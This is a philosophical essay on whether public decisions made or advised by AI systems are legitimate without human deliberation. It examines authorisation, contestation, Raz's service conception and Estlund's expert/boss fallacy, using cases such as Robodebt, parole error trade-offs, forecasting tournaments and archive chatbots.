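# Does democratic legitimacy require human deliberation over AI-assisted public decisions?

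## The question and its terms

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise on, draft and sometimes make decisions that bind people, such as who receives a benefit, whom the tax office audits and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues note in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts and bureaucracies increasingly use it. Political philosophers ask whether the body that makes any binding decision has the right to make it. In a democracy, the usual grounds for that right are elections, statutes, officials who weigh the case and courts that hear complaints. The question here is whether such a decision can be legitimate if no human has deliberated on it, even when the AI's answer is correct.

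Suppose a woman called Marta applies to a city housing agency for help with her rent. The agency's AI system processes her file and recommends refusal because her household income is slightly above the legal limit. The recommendation is correct, and an experienced caseworker with time to review the file would have refused for the same reason. The responsible official has forty files to clear before five o'clock. He signs the refusal without opening Marta's file, and she receives a letter in his name.

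Marta got the answer the law prescribes, and a more careful official would have given her no more money, so it is not obvious what, if anything, is missing. Still, the letter implies that somebody considered her application, and nobody did. Perhaps that small dishonesty is the only fault, and the agency could fix it by removing the signature. Or perhaps an accountable human must have their own reasons for refusing a person public support. Choosing between these answers depends on what legitimacy is and whose deliberation it might require.

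### Legitimacy and what people confuse with it

Legitimacy here means the moral right of a body or procedure to make decisions that bind people. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* describes it similarly, as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power. Social scientists often use the word instead for people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is entitled to bind them. This is perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments can measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), an influential source of this usage is the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on such beliefs.

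Writers on automated government often confuse the two senses, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. One of their examples is the technology scholar danah boyd, who wrote that data are legitimate when people share a belief that they are sound. Stone and Mittelstadt object that a person who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, which an opinion poll could not refute. They also argue that public belief is likely to be a poor guide in this field, because many systems are proprietary and closed to outside inspection, computation seems objective, and people rarely re-examine a service once they depend on it every day. A survey showing that most applicants trusted the housing agency's AI would matter to the agency, but it would not show that the agency had treated Marta as it should.

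Legitimacy also differs from justice. The income limit in Marta's case may be unjustly low, but the agency may still have the right to apply it. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that just institutions are always legitimate, but that unjust ones can be legitimate too. Philip Pettit, a theorist of republican freedom, separates the two ideas further. He holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes even a perfectly just order in an inappropriate way.

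Legality means compliance with the law in force. In a democracy, an official who acts outside the law usually lacks the legislature's permission, so illegality counts heavily against legitimacy. Legality is weaker evidence for legitimacy. A parliament could make it legal for officials to sign decisions they haven't read, and one could still ask whether it ought to have that power. Efficiency concerns the time and money a decision takes. It is a good reason to want a system, but does not adequately explain on its own why anyone must submit to it.

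Stone and Mittelstadt keep these matters apart with a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar, which distinguishes who holds power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Legitimacy, they argue, concerns the "who" question, such as why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, decides whether a defendant gets bail. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how someone exercises power, yet much of the literature treats them as the grounds of legitimacy. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for instance, argue that automation undermines the legitimacy of administrative agencies by eroding their claims to expertise and efficiency. Stone and Mittelstadt object that such criticism seems to imply that an agency's power would be legitimate if its errors were fixed.

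Their main illustration is a friend who is bad with money. You invest well, wish her well, and would manage her finances better than she does, but none of this entitles you to take them over. The example is persuasive, perhaps largely because the money is the friend's own. A public budget is different, because nobody has a prior right to settle her own claim on it. Somebody other than Marta has to decide her application, so it is fair to ask why that should not be whoever, or whatever, decides best. The example therefore shows that competence does not always confer authority, but it leaves open whether competence might do so when one person has to decide for another anyway.

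### Who deliberates, and what the AI does

Deliberation also has two senses in this debate, and a decision can involve either kind without the other. In official deliberation, the person or panel responsible for a decision weighs reasons before making it, as a caseworker does with a file or a judge with a case. In public deliberation, citizens or their representatives exchange reasons about what should be done, as when a city council argues over who should get rent support.

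The AI's role also varies. It may advise, by giving an official a recommendation or a score. It may draft, by writing the letter, regulation or judgment that an official then adopts. Or it may decide, with its output taking effect without further human action. The housing agency's rulebook would list its system as an adviser, but if the official signs whatever it recommends, the system is in effect deciding.

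A common vocabulary for the human's role comes from the debate on robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches or can override it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies the distinction to tax enforcement. Algorithms might pick people for audit only when an official asks for names (in the loop). They might sort through data continuously and, without being asked, issue recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses that officials can choose whether to carry out (on the loop). Or the machines might handle everything (out of the loop). The United Arab Emirates' plan of April 2026 to run half of its government services on AI agents without human intervention falls into this last category. Ramos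 and Stojmenova Duh criticise the plan.

The middle position covers two arrangements that differ in a way that has some practical importance. The weapon on the loop fires unless someone stops it, whereas Danaher's tax system has no effect until an official acts. If the human is inattentive, the weapon fires, but the tax case stalls unless the official habitually approves everything.

All three labels concern a person's power to start or stop an action, and they leave open whether that person thinks about it. Marta's official is in the loop, since no refusal goes out without his signature. Danaher makes the same observation in general terms: people can scrutinise an algorithm's recommendations, or they can become mere implementers of them. (His larger argument, that systems too opaque for people to understand threaten legitimacy even when their results are good, is a separate matter.)

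### Three claims in one

The claim that legitimacy requires human deliberation can mean at least three things, and people who accept that wording may disagree about all three.

- The official-deliberation claim: the responsible official or panel must weigh the reasons behind each output before it binds anyone.
- The authorisation claim: citizens or their legislators must deliberate on whether an agency may use the system, for what and within which limits. Authorisation is the prior decision by a legislature or other accountable body that settles this.
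- The contestation claim: affected people must be able to challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it.

These claims differ greatly in how much human thought they require. The official-deliberation claim requires some thought about every case. The authorisation claim requires it at the start and whenever the terms of use change. The contestation claim requires it only when somebody complains. Many people never complain, so a government could satisfy this claim even if no human had considered most of its decisions.

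In practice, too, one of these claims can hold when another does not. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants for risk and informs decisions on detention before trial. A judge may think carefully about both the score and the defendant, so official deliberation is present. But by designing the score, the company gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that a new power of this kind needs its own justification, and the judge's deliberation, however careful, cannot provide it.

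In insurance, by contrast, parliaments and regulators decide who may sell policies, how much capital an insurer must hold and which forms of discrimination are unlawful, but legislators do not review individual premiums. Stone and Mittelstadt propose the same division for automated systems, with existing democratic institutions setting the limits and experts settling the technical questions within them. On that model, a refusal like Marta's could be legitimate even if nobody had read her file, depending on what the legislature had approved. If the statute gives the decision to an official, signing without reading the file departs from its terms, and the authorisation claim itself counts against the agency. Amending the statute to let the system decide would remove that objection but not the official-deliberation objection.

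Contestation can also exist on its own. A city might buy a system without any debate, use it to refuse applications with no official involved, and give everyone who asks a full rehearing before a human panel.

### The accuracy assumption and two scandals

The hard version of the question needs a supposition, which can be called the accuracy assumption: for argument's sake, the AI's outputs are at least as correct as those of the humans it would replace. It is a comparison and does not make the system infallible. Nor is it a factual claim about any system that a government now runs. Its use is like that of a control in an experiment. If critics object to unread decisions only because such decisions are often wrong, the objection should vanish once the supposition is in place. Whatever remains is an objection to the absence of deliberation itself. (The supposition also takes for granted that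 there is a correct answer to be had, which is plausible for an income limit and much less so for many questions of policy.)

The two scandals people most often cite against automated government do not test this version of the question, because the outputs were wrong in both.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), explained the method in an overview that the Tasmanian Times reprinted in its *Report* (2023). The welfare department compared the income recipients had declared with the figures their employers had given the tax office. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, although the law tied benefits to what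 a person actually earned in each fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed support. If the employer's figure covered the whole year, averaging would assign her an income of A$500 in each of 26 fortnights, and she could receive a bill for money she had been fully entitled to. The scheme initially covered 866,857 suspected overpayments from three financial years, whereas officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

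Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun pointed out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The same article took the inquiry's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop, which is only partly right. The officers who reviewed files before 2015 did protect people, because they checked the record, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. But in 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the new scheme, in which staff still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when no one replied, so human involvement made little difference to a person who had never received the letter. For automated decisions, the inquiry itself recommended a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and algorithms open to independent experts. These are closer to authorisation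 and contestation than to a rule that an official must consider every output.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" with self-learning elements to find parents who might be wrongly claiming childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and investigated them. The data protection authority later fined the tax authorities 2.75 million euros for data violations that included discriminatory processing of applicants' dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The parliamentary inquiry behind the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024, roughly "blind to people and law") examined fraud policy more widely and found unsubstantiated risk scores and officials who treated people as fraudsters over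 small mistakes.

A supporter of automation can accept all these findings and reply that governments should build better systems. The scandals give strong reason to demand proof of accuracy before anyone relies on an automated system, but they don't refute that reply. They also show that a vote or an avenue of appeal can exist formally and still provide very little of what the other two claims, authorisation and contestation, require. The Dutch parliament had voted for the benefit laws, and administrative courts could hear complaints, but the inquiry concluded that members of parliament had passed poor-quality laws and that the courts had ignored devastating results they knew about. In Australia, Cabinet approved Robodebt on a proposal stating that no new legislation was necessary, although departmental advice had been that it was.

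Whether better systems would be enough depends on what makes a procedure legitimate. Instrumentalists hold that legitimacy depends on the quality of the results. If the accuracy assumption is true, they should find little wrong with Marta's refusal, unless the habit of signing decisions without reading the files does harm elsewhere. Proceduralists hold that legitimacy depends on features of the procedure itself, such as equal participation, so they will want to know who had a say in adopting the system and whether Marta could follow and answer its reasoning. Mixed views count both procedure and results. Danaher prefers a mixed view because each pure view has consequences that few would accept. Concern for results alone could excuse cruelty to a witness if it produced more accurate evidence, and concern for procedure alone could excuse a respectful hearing that clearly led to a bad decision.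 On some mixed views, a large enough gain in accuracy could make up for the unread file, while on others procedure and results are separate conditions and a government must meet both.

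## Whether accurate results are enough

An instrumentalist would answer Marta's complaint by saying that officials weigh reasons because doing so usually helps them decide correctly, and that they no longer need to if an AI system decides correctly more often without them. Richard Arneson, an American political philosopher and a leading defender of instrumentalism, holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, because a vote or an office is power over other people. In his view, a person should have such power only so far as giving it to them produces the best results overall. Arneson developed this position in debates about democracy, but it applies equally well to caseworkers. The official who signed Marta's refusal has no personal claim to decide her case that could outweigh her interest in a correct answer.

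The argument is stronger from the perspective of the person affected. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised competently by competent people. The essay is about voters and proposes restricting the vote to citizens with sufficient political competence. But if this right exists, it presumably also covers benefit offices and parole boards. A government that knowingly keeps the less accurate of two decision-makers imposes avoidable mistakes on people who cannot opt out.

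In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an AI ruler that has read everything in digital form, knows what citizens want and acts on its own judgment of justice and the common good. He argues that if engineers could overcome the problems of bias, hacking and manipulation, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing political decisions to such an AI as a moral obligation. Lechterman thinks anyone who finds this troubling needs a better case for democracy. Many people apparently do not find it troubling. In a 2021 survey he cites, 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

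### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. He asks how anyone can have a duty to subject their own judgment to someone else's. On his "service conception", an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021) explains the parts of this conception in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, using the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina.

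Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A club's board, for example, should consider the good running of the club, which already matters to members. For an AI that advises a parole panel, the relevant reasons are those the law gives the panel, such as the risk to the public and the prisoner's conduct. An accurate system could still fail to meet this standard. It might predict reoffending from a prisoner's postcode, which could be a reliable sign but is not a reason to keep anyone in prison.

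The normal justification thesis is the part most favourable to AI. Under this thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by working from those reasons yourself. The test does not require the authority to be elected or human. The AI therefore passes if panel members make fewer mistakes by following it, but only as an authority over the panel. Marta's letter does not direct her to do anything, so the thesis explains more easily why an official should follow the AI than why Marta should accept the result.

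*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory of authority to government and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. An AI that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 12% is at most a theoretical authority, but a recommendation to refuse release also involves a judgment about how much risk is too much.

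According to the pre-emption thesis, a binding directive replaces the reasons that the authority was meant to weigh, so people should not weigh the directive alongside those reasons. Raz compares it to a case that a court has decided and the parties may not argue again. A panel member who receives the AI's recommendation and then reconsiders the prison record on which the AI relied counts the record twice and may lose the AI's advantage. On this view, deliberating afresh about every output means refusing to treat the AI as an authority at all.

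The thesis has limits even on Raz's terms. A directive displaces only reasons within its scope, so if the prisoner had a stroke last week and the AI's data do not include it, the panel should take the stroke into account. Quigley goes further, arguing that an automatic habit of obeying the state, if it can be overridden, would probably lead to better outcomes than deference that excludes contrary reasons altogether. An official with that habit would almost always follow the AI, but would stop when a recommendation was plainly meant for a different person. This policy seems more sensible, and it requires someone to notice oddities, which is much less demanding than weighing the reasons in every case.

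Raz adds a condition that looks more promising for defenders of human deliberation. On some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A yacht club member who does not care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the rule to the board, but if deciding were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might lack authority over the matter. Choosing a spouse is a clearer case. But the condition protects the person subject to the authority, and Marta was never going to decide her own application. Making that decision is not very important to the caseworker's life either. The condition has more force when citizens as a whole decide how generous rent support should be. It then supports the authorisation claim, but only if Raz's idea, which he framed for individuals, is extended to a group.

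Raz accepts that his two conditions, normal justification and the importance of deciding for oneself, are not always sufficient. In *The Problem of Authority*, he discusses the common criticism that political authority also presupposes a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps consent or membership of the same community. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Such a critic can accept that the AI is an excellent adviser and still deny that its good advice gives it a right to rule.

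### The price of review

In an invented example, a parole panel has 1,000 cases to decide. A decision is wrong if it releases someone who reoffends or keeps in prison someone who would not have reoffended. The panel alone gets 150 cases wrong, and the AI alone gets 50 wrong. When the panel reviews the AI's recommendations and can overrule them, 80 decisions are wrong.

Compared with the panel alone, the combination is a large improvement. Compared with the AI alone, review costs 30 wrong decisions. This could happen if the panel overruled the AI 70 times. In 20 of those cases the AI was wrong and the panel put it right, but in the other 50 the AI was right and the panel introduced a mistake, so the total rises from 50 to 80. (Whether real reviewers behave like this is a matter for studies of human-AI teams.)

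Anyone who defends review must say what benefit justifies those 30 wrong decisions. Suppose one of them concerns a prisoner called Daniel. The AI would have released him, and he would not have reoffended. After careful discussion, the panel decided against release, so he spends another two years in prison. Daniel can be sure that people considered his case, but he might reasonably ask why he should value that more than two years of freedom.

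One possible answer is that review serves as insurance, because the AI might fail in a way that nobody notices, perhaps after the prison population changes. Suppose that in a bad year the AI alone would get 300 cases wrong, and the reviewing panel would reduce that to 150. Review then adds 30 errors in a normal year and prevents 150 in a bad one. If p is the chance of a bad year, review reduces the expected number of errors when 150p is greater than 30(1 − p), or when p is above one in six. An instrumentalist can accept this reasoning, because it values review only for the mistakes it prevents.

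The accuracy assumption excludes the bad years, so a person who thinks deliberation matters in itself must instead argue that giving every prisoner a human decision justifies about one additional wrong decision in every 33 cases. That view isn't absurd, and it may depend on which mistakes the panel adds, since most people would not regard 30 unnecessary refusals and 30 new crimes as the same loss. But if the panel reviewed only the cases of prisoners who asked, and one in ten asked, it would add 3 wrong decisions instead of 30, assuming their cases were typical. On these figures, the contestation claim is therefore much easier to defend than the official-deliberation claim.

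### From single cases to policy

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) examines whether the same reasoning would justify letting an AI make policy. It begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with legislatures of ordinary people drawn by lot. Each legislature would handle one subject, such as agriculture or taxation, and have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with a hundred leaving each year. Wealthy interests would have little reason to spend money on influencing these members, because each would have a small influence over one policy area for a short time. Guerrero argues that this system might govern better than elected politicians do and respond better to public opinion.

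An AI might do better still on both counts. Slater imagines a system called Landru, which learns what the whole population wants from surveys and social media and designs laws that people generally agree are far superior to those of their politicians. The politicians start to copy its proposals. Eventually one of them departs from its guidance, the results are bad, and a referendum hands all policy decisions to Landru. It can give every citizen's view equal weight and change a policy at any time, without waiting for an election. If responsiveness and good government should determine how a country makes its laws, a country that could build Landru ought to use it. (Guerrero does not claim that these are the only things that matter, as Slater acknowledges.)

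Slater treats this result as a reason to reject the premise. He compares the case to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The assistant wrongs his employer even though she would have requested the same furniture later. Similarly, citizens under Landru get laws they would have chosen, but they don't choose them. Slater argues that the group loses its autonomy because it no longer directs its own affairs.

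The comparison with the assistant works better for legislation than for parole. How to furnish the office is the employer's decision, and a country's laws are similarly its citizens' decision, but a prisoner's release is not his alone to decide. Slater's conclusion also rules out little. He would let an AI draft policies if the public then had a say on them and could learn the reasons behind them. One vote to install Landru would not be enough, because autonomy has to persist, but he leaves open how often people must vote and in what detail. His view is therefore a demanding version of the authorisation claim.

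Some of Landru's practical advantages are also doubtful. The political theorist Lachlan Umbers argues that under Guerrero's scheme the wealthy could still fund the experts who advise the legislators. The wealthy could presumably also fund the research that Landru relies on.

### Estlund's reply to rule by experts

Long before anybody proposed an AI legislature, philosophers debated epistocracy, which is rule by those who know best. David Estlund, who coined the term, rejects epistocracy but takes the case for it seriously. As he reconstructs it, the argument has three premises:

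1. Some answers to political questions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone decides them.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better should have authority over those who know less.

It follows that the knowledgeable should rule, but they need not be a permanent upper class. Danaher, following Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that a group might know best about a narrow set of decisions for a limited time. The argument can therefore support using a single AI system in a single agency.

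Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that anyone knows them better than anyone else. *Estlund on Epistocracy* notes that Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. He instead attacks the third premise, that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, begins with the old comparison between politics and medicine. It would be stupid to put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. Expertise would have to replace consent as the source of authority, and Estlund thinks it cannot. He answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

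Estlund bases his argument for the retort on what people can reasonably doubt. If one religion were true and knowledge conferred authority, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, even people who sincerely doubted that they had such knowledge. Most people would reject that. But a justification cannot require everyone's agreement, because then a Nazi could block any arrangement by objecting to it. Estlund therefore requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which exclude those of the crazy and the vicious but include those of many people who are simply mistaken. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applied this requirement to the economist Bryan Caplan's case for the superior political judgment of economists. Even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and Estlund thinks that is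 enough to defeat the justification.

Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to reach good decisions, at least more often than chance. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could settle its elections by tossing a coin, which gives everyone the same influence. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately believes the jury got it wrong, but the verdict would not bind him in this way if juries decided at random. Estlund thinks democracy is the most accurate of the procedures that are acceptable to all qualified points of view.

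This formula does not rule out AI. Estlund's acceptability requirement is a threshold, and among procedures that meet it, the more accurate one is preferred. On the parole figures, the panel may have authority that the AI lacks, but only while some qualified point of view can reject the AI. Without that objection, Estlund's reasoning would seem to favour the AI.

Critics also doubt that the requirement can rule out epistocracy without ruling out democracy. Mulligan argues that these objections to epistocracy also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. A reasonable citizen can doubt that voters know what they are doing. Estlund answers that democracy makes a smaller claim, because it only has to be somewhat reliable and nobody has to accept that a particular group is wise. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, and some qualified people may not accept even the smaller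 claim.

### A ruler with no faction

Much of the distrust of human experts concerns their interests. Economists have careers and incomes, and a government of graduates might favour graduates. An AI of the kind Lechterman imagines belongs to no class and wants no privileges. A popular egalitarian objection to rule by experts (epistocracy) is that giving some people more power than others marks them as superior. This objection is weaker against an AI that does not live among citizens as a privileged member of their society, and Lechterman doubts that it succeeds against such an AI. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, agrees that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) similarly argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of obligations and rights, but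 that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense.

Estlund's reply withstands this test better than the egalitarian one because it doesn't depend on the experts being selfish. He remarks that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that governments could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The problem is that atheists can reasonably doubt the source. They could still do so if the pope were perfectly disinterested, and people could reasonably doubt a disinterested machine in the same way.

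Although a machine has no interests, people with interests choose its training data and decide what counts as an error, as the company behind the COMPAS risk score did. A citizen who has no objection to the software can therefore still reasonably distrust its owner.

The weight of such doubts depends on the task. Someone who rejects an AI's view of what justice requires has as good a claim to be reasonable as the atheist, and many political questions have no agreed right answer to test the AI against. Someone who rejects its addition of Marta's payslips has a weaker claim, since anyone can check the sum. Predictions fall between these cases. A long public record of successful predictions ought gradually to make doubt less reasonable, so Estlund's reply is only as strong here as the grounds for doubting that record.

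Donahue looks for an objection that would remain even if nobody doubted the AI's accuracy. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. His argument has some appeal for decisions such as extending civil rights, where it matters that a society reached the right view by its own efforts. It's hard to see a comparable achievement in people deciding 1,000 parole cases themselves, especially if that leads to 30 avoidable mistakes.

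### Errors nobody can count

The parole example assumes knowledge of who was right, which no real parole board has. When a board refuses someone parole, that person stays in prison, so no one learns whether they would have reoffended. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

The gap may be larger than it seems. Suppose the panel releases 400 of its 1,000 prisoners and refuses 600. Of those released, 60 commit another crime. These are visible mistakes, although even this number is uncertain because the police do not detect every crime. Of the 600 refused, anywhere from none to all might have stayed out of trouble if released. From the records alone, we can therefore tell only that the panel made between 60 and 660 wrong decisions. The 150 in the example would include 90 wrong refusals, which nobody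 could identify from the files.

The same difficulty affects the comparison with the AI. We can check the outcome when the panel released a prisoner whom the AI would have refused, but not when the panel refused a prisoner whom the AI would have released. Putting the AI in charge would not solve this. If it wrongly refused everyone with a certain kind of record, no one could discover the error by seeing how those prisoners behaved after release.

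Researchers can narrow the gap by comparing strict and lenient panels that receive similar cases, and tracking the behaviour of the additional people the lenient panels release. They can also estimate what refused prisoners would have done from the behaviour of similar people who went free, but the panel may have refused those prisoners because of something in the interview that the data do not include. A board could also release some prisoners at random, which would give the cleanest evidence, but few politicians would defend it. Each method estimates errors under its own assumptions rather than simply counting them.

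Raz holds that a body can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets his conditions, since otherwise their obedience is haphazard. Placani doubts that people can generally know this, partly because it is often vague whether following an authority has improved their conformity with reason. The obstacle is more concrete in the parole case. The AI may be better than the panel, but if no one can establish that it is, it lacks authority over its subjects by Raz's standard.

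*Authority and Expertise* raises a similar difficulty without an acceptability requirement like Estlund's. It argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a way to compensate for the subject's own unreliability, and only if a policy of obeying the expert does not bring back very similar problems. A panel that judges risk badly may also be bad at identifying which AI judges it well. A published track record would help, because comparing scores is easier than assessing prisoners, but the missing outcomes make that record incomplete.

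This gives a reasonable citizen a specific ground for doubting the machine, as Estlund's reply requires, but it is no evidence that the human panel is more accurate, since nobody can count the panel's errors either. It gives Marta very little ground for doubt, because her household's income is a matter of record and an auditor could test the housing agency's AI on a sample of files within a week.

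### How realistic the accuracy assumption is in 2026

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of missing outcomes because every question eventually gets an answer that all competitors can see. They provide some of the best evidence on whether AI judgment can match that of skilled humans. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable.

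On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants had predicted the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and other outcomes. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Mantic, a British AI forecasting start-up, has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

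The win is impressive, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions reached only about four months ahead. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing AI firms, describes recent tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head contests. Still, these successes make it unreasonable to dismiss the accuracy assumption as science fiction, at least for short-range questions with clear answers.

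Public decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts. A parole panel wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, and a ministry wants to know what will happen to rents if it raises the income limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions, though improving. Causal questions, such as whether the higher limit would itself push rents up, are even harder to score. To study them, the institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. A parole panel can't rerun its decisions this way, so the evidence for AI accuracy is weakest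 for the decisions whose errors are also hardest to observe.

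## What accuracy means in history and policy

A forecast of the oil price eventually turns out right or wrong, and so does a prediction about a prisoner if the parole board releases him. Many questions that governments have to answer cannot be checked this way. Nobody can wait to see whether a disaster was an accident or a crime, or whether a certain level of hardship is too much. These are interpretive questions, whose answers depend partly on judgments of meaning, significance or value. It is unclear what the accuracy assumption means for them, because it is not obvious what a correct answer would be.

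### Four layers of an answer

An AI's answer to a question about history or policy usually has four parts: the facts it states, which facts it includes, the significance it gives them, and the action it recommends. Evidence has a different role in each.

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet nuclear plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, contaminating villages, which the authorities evacuated. Soviet officials either kept silent or spoke of a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. Suppose a regional government now asks an AI to write an eighty-word text for a public memorial and to advise on whether to compensate the descendants of the evacuated families.

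Evidence can settle most of the facts, but a model can still get them badly wrong. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), by Ortu, Yook and colleagues, describes a request for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957. The model produced a fluent account of a dam that burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. The dam burst was fictional, and records can refute it. Other facts are harder to establish. There is a true number of people who later died of cancer because of the 1957 Kyshtym explosion, but we may never know it because cancers have many causes.

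The memorial text has room for perhaps five facts. One draft might mention the explosion, the evacuation and the clean-up, while another might give half its length to the years of official denial. Every sentence in both could be true. Evidence can still show that a text without the denial would leave visitors with a false picture of what happened to the villagers, but it cannot settle whether the last ten words should name a village or explain how the tank's cooling failed.

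The significance of the explosion is less settled. It could be an example of careless engineering, of the harm done by the nuclear arms race, or of what happens when a state can hide its mistakes. The records rule out some interpretations, such as the official one that it was minor, but are consistent with several others. A person's choice among those depends on what they think a state owes the people it endangers.

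An AI could estimate how many descendants would claim compensation and how much the payments would cost. Whether to pay them also depends on whether a government should answer for the acts of a state that no longer exists, and on what else the money could fund. Evidence therefore stops being enough to settle the answer at some point during the selection of facts, well before anyone makes a recommendation, though it still rules out bad answers after that.

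Marta's application has the same four layers, but the legislature settled most of them in advance, which no law has done for the memorial. Legislators specified which facts count, what an income above the limit means, and that the result is refusal. All that remains is to add up her household's income, so "accurate" has a clear meaning in her case.

### Asking an archive a question

Some public archives now offer AI assistants that answer questions about the past. The European Parliament's archive has one called Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, and Luxembourg's national library has another. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, by Finn and Khosrowi, a historian and a philosopher, describes how these assistants work. The archive digitises part of its collection and builds an index of the documents. When someone asks a question, the software searches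 the index for the documents that seem most relevant and gives them to a language model, which writes a short answer with references. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep the answer close to the sources, but it does not always succeed.

An answer can rest on very few documents. According to Finn and Khosrowi, Archibot uses at most ten documents for each question, drawn from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. An answer to "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", a question the archive suggests, would therefore rest on at most ten documents from 5% of the available files. Before that, officials had decided what to write down, archivists what to keep, and project managers what to digitise. Digitisation can also remove information, such as a change of ink that reveals a second writer, and text-recognition software can introduce errors.

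Finn and Khosrowi object to the promise of "instant history" in both the assistants and the way institutions advertise them. Anthropic's president announced that Archibot turned weeks of archival research into seconds of discovery, and the Parliament's website invited people to chat directly with the archive's documents. The assistant adds an intermediary, though one admirer wrote on LinkedIn that this knowledge was finally available in a way that was "not intermediated". A historian selects sources by stated criteria, asks who produced them and why, compares them with other research and defends an interpretation that colleagues can dispute. The assistant goes straight from a question to an "answer", a word that suggests there is only one. Yet it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, or even when the wording is identical.

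The assistant selects facts and gives them significance while appearing only to report them. This is a strong objection to how institutions present the assistants, and most of Finn and Khosrowi's remedies concern presentation. They suggest that archives state which documents the assistant can use, separate finding documents from interpreting them, and perhaps call the result a "document synthesis".

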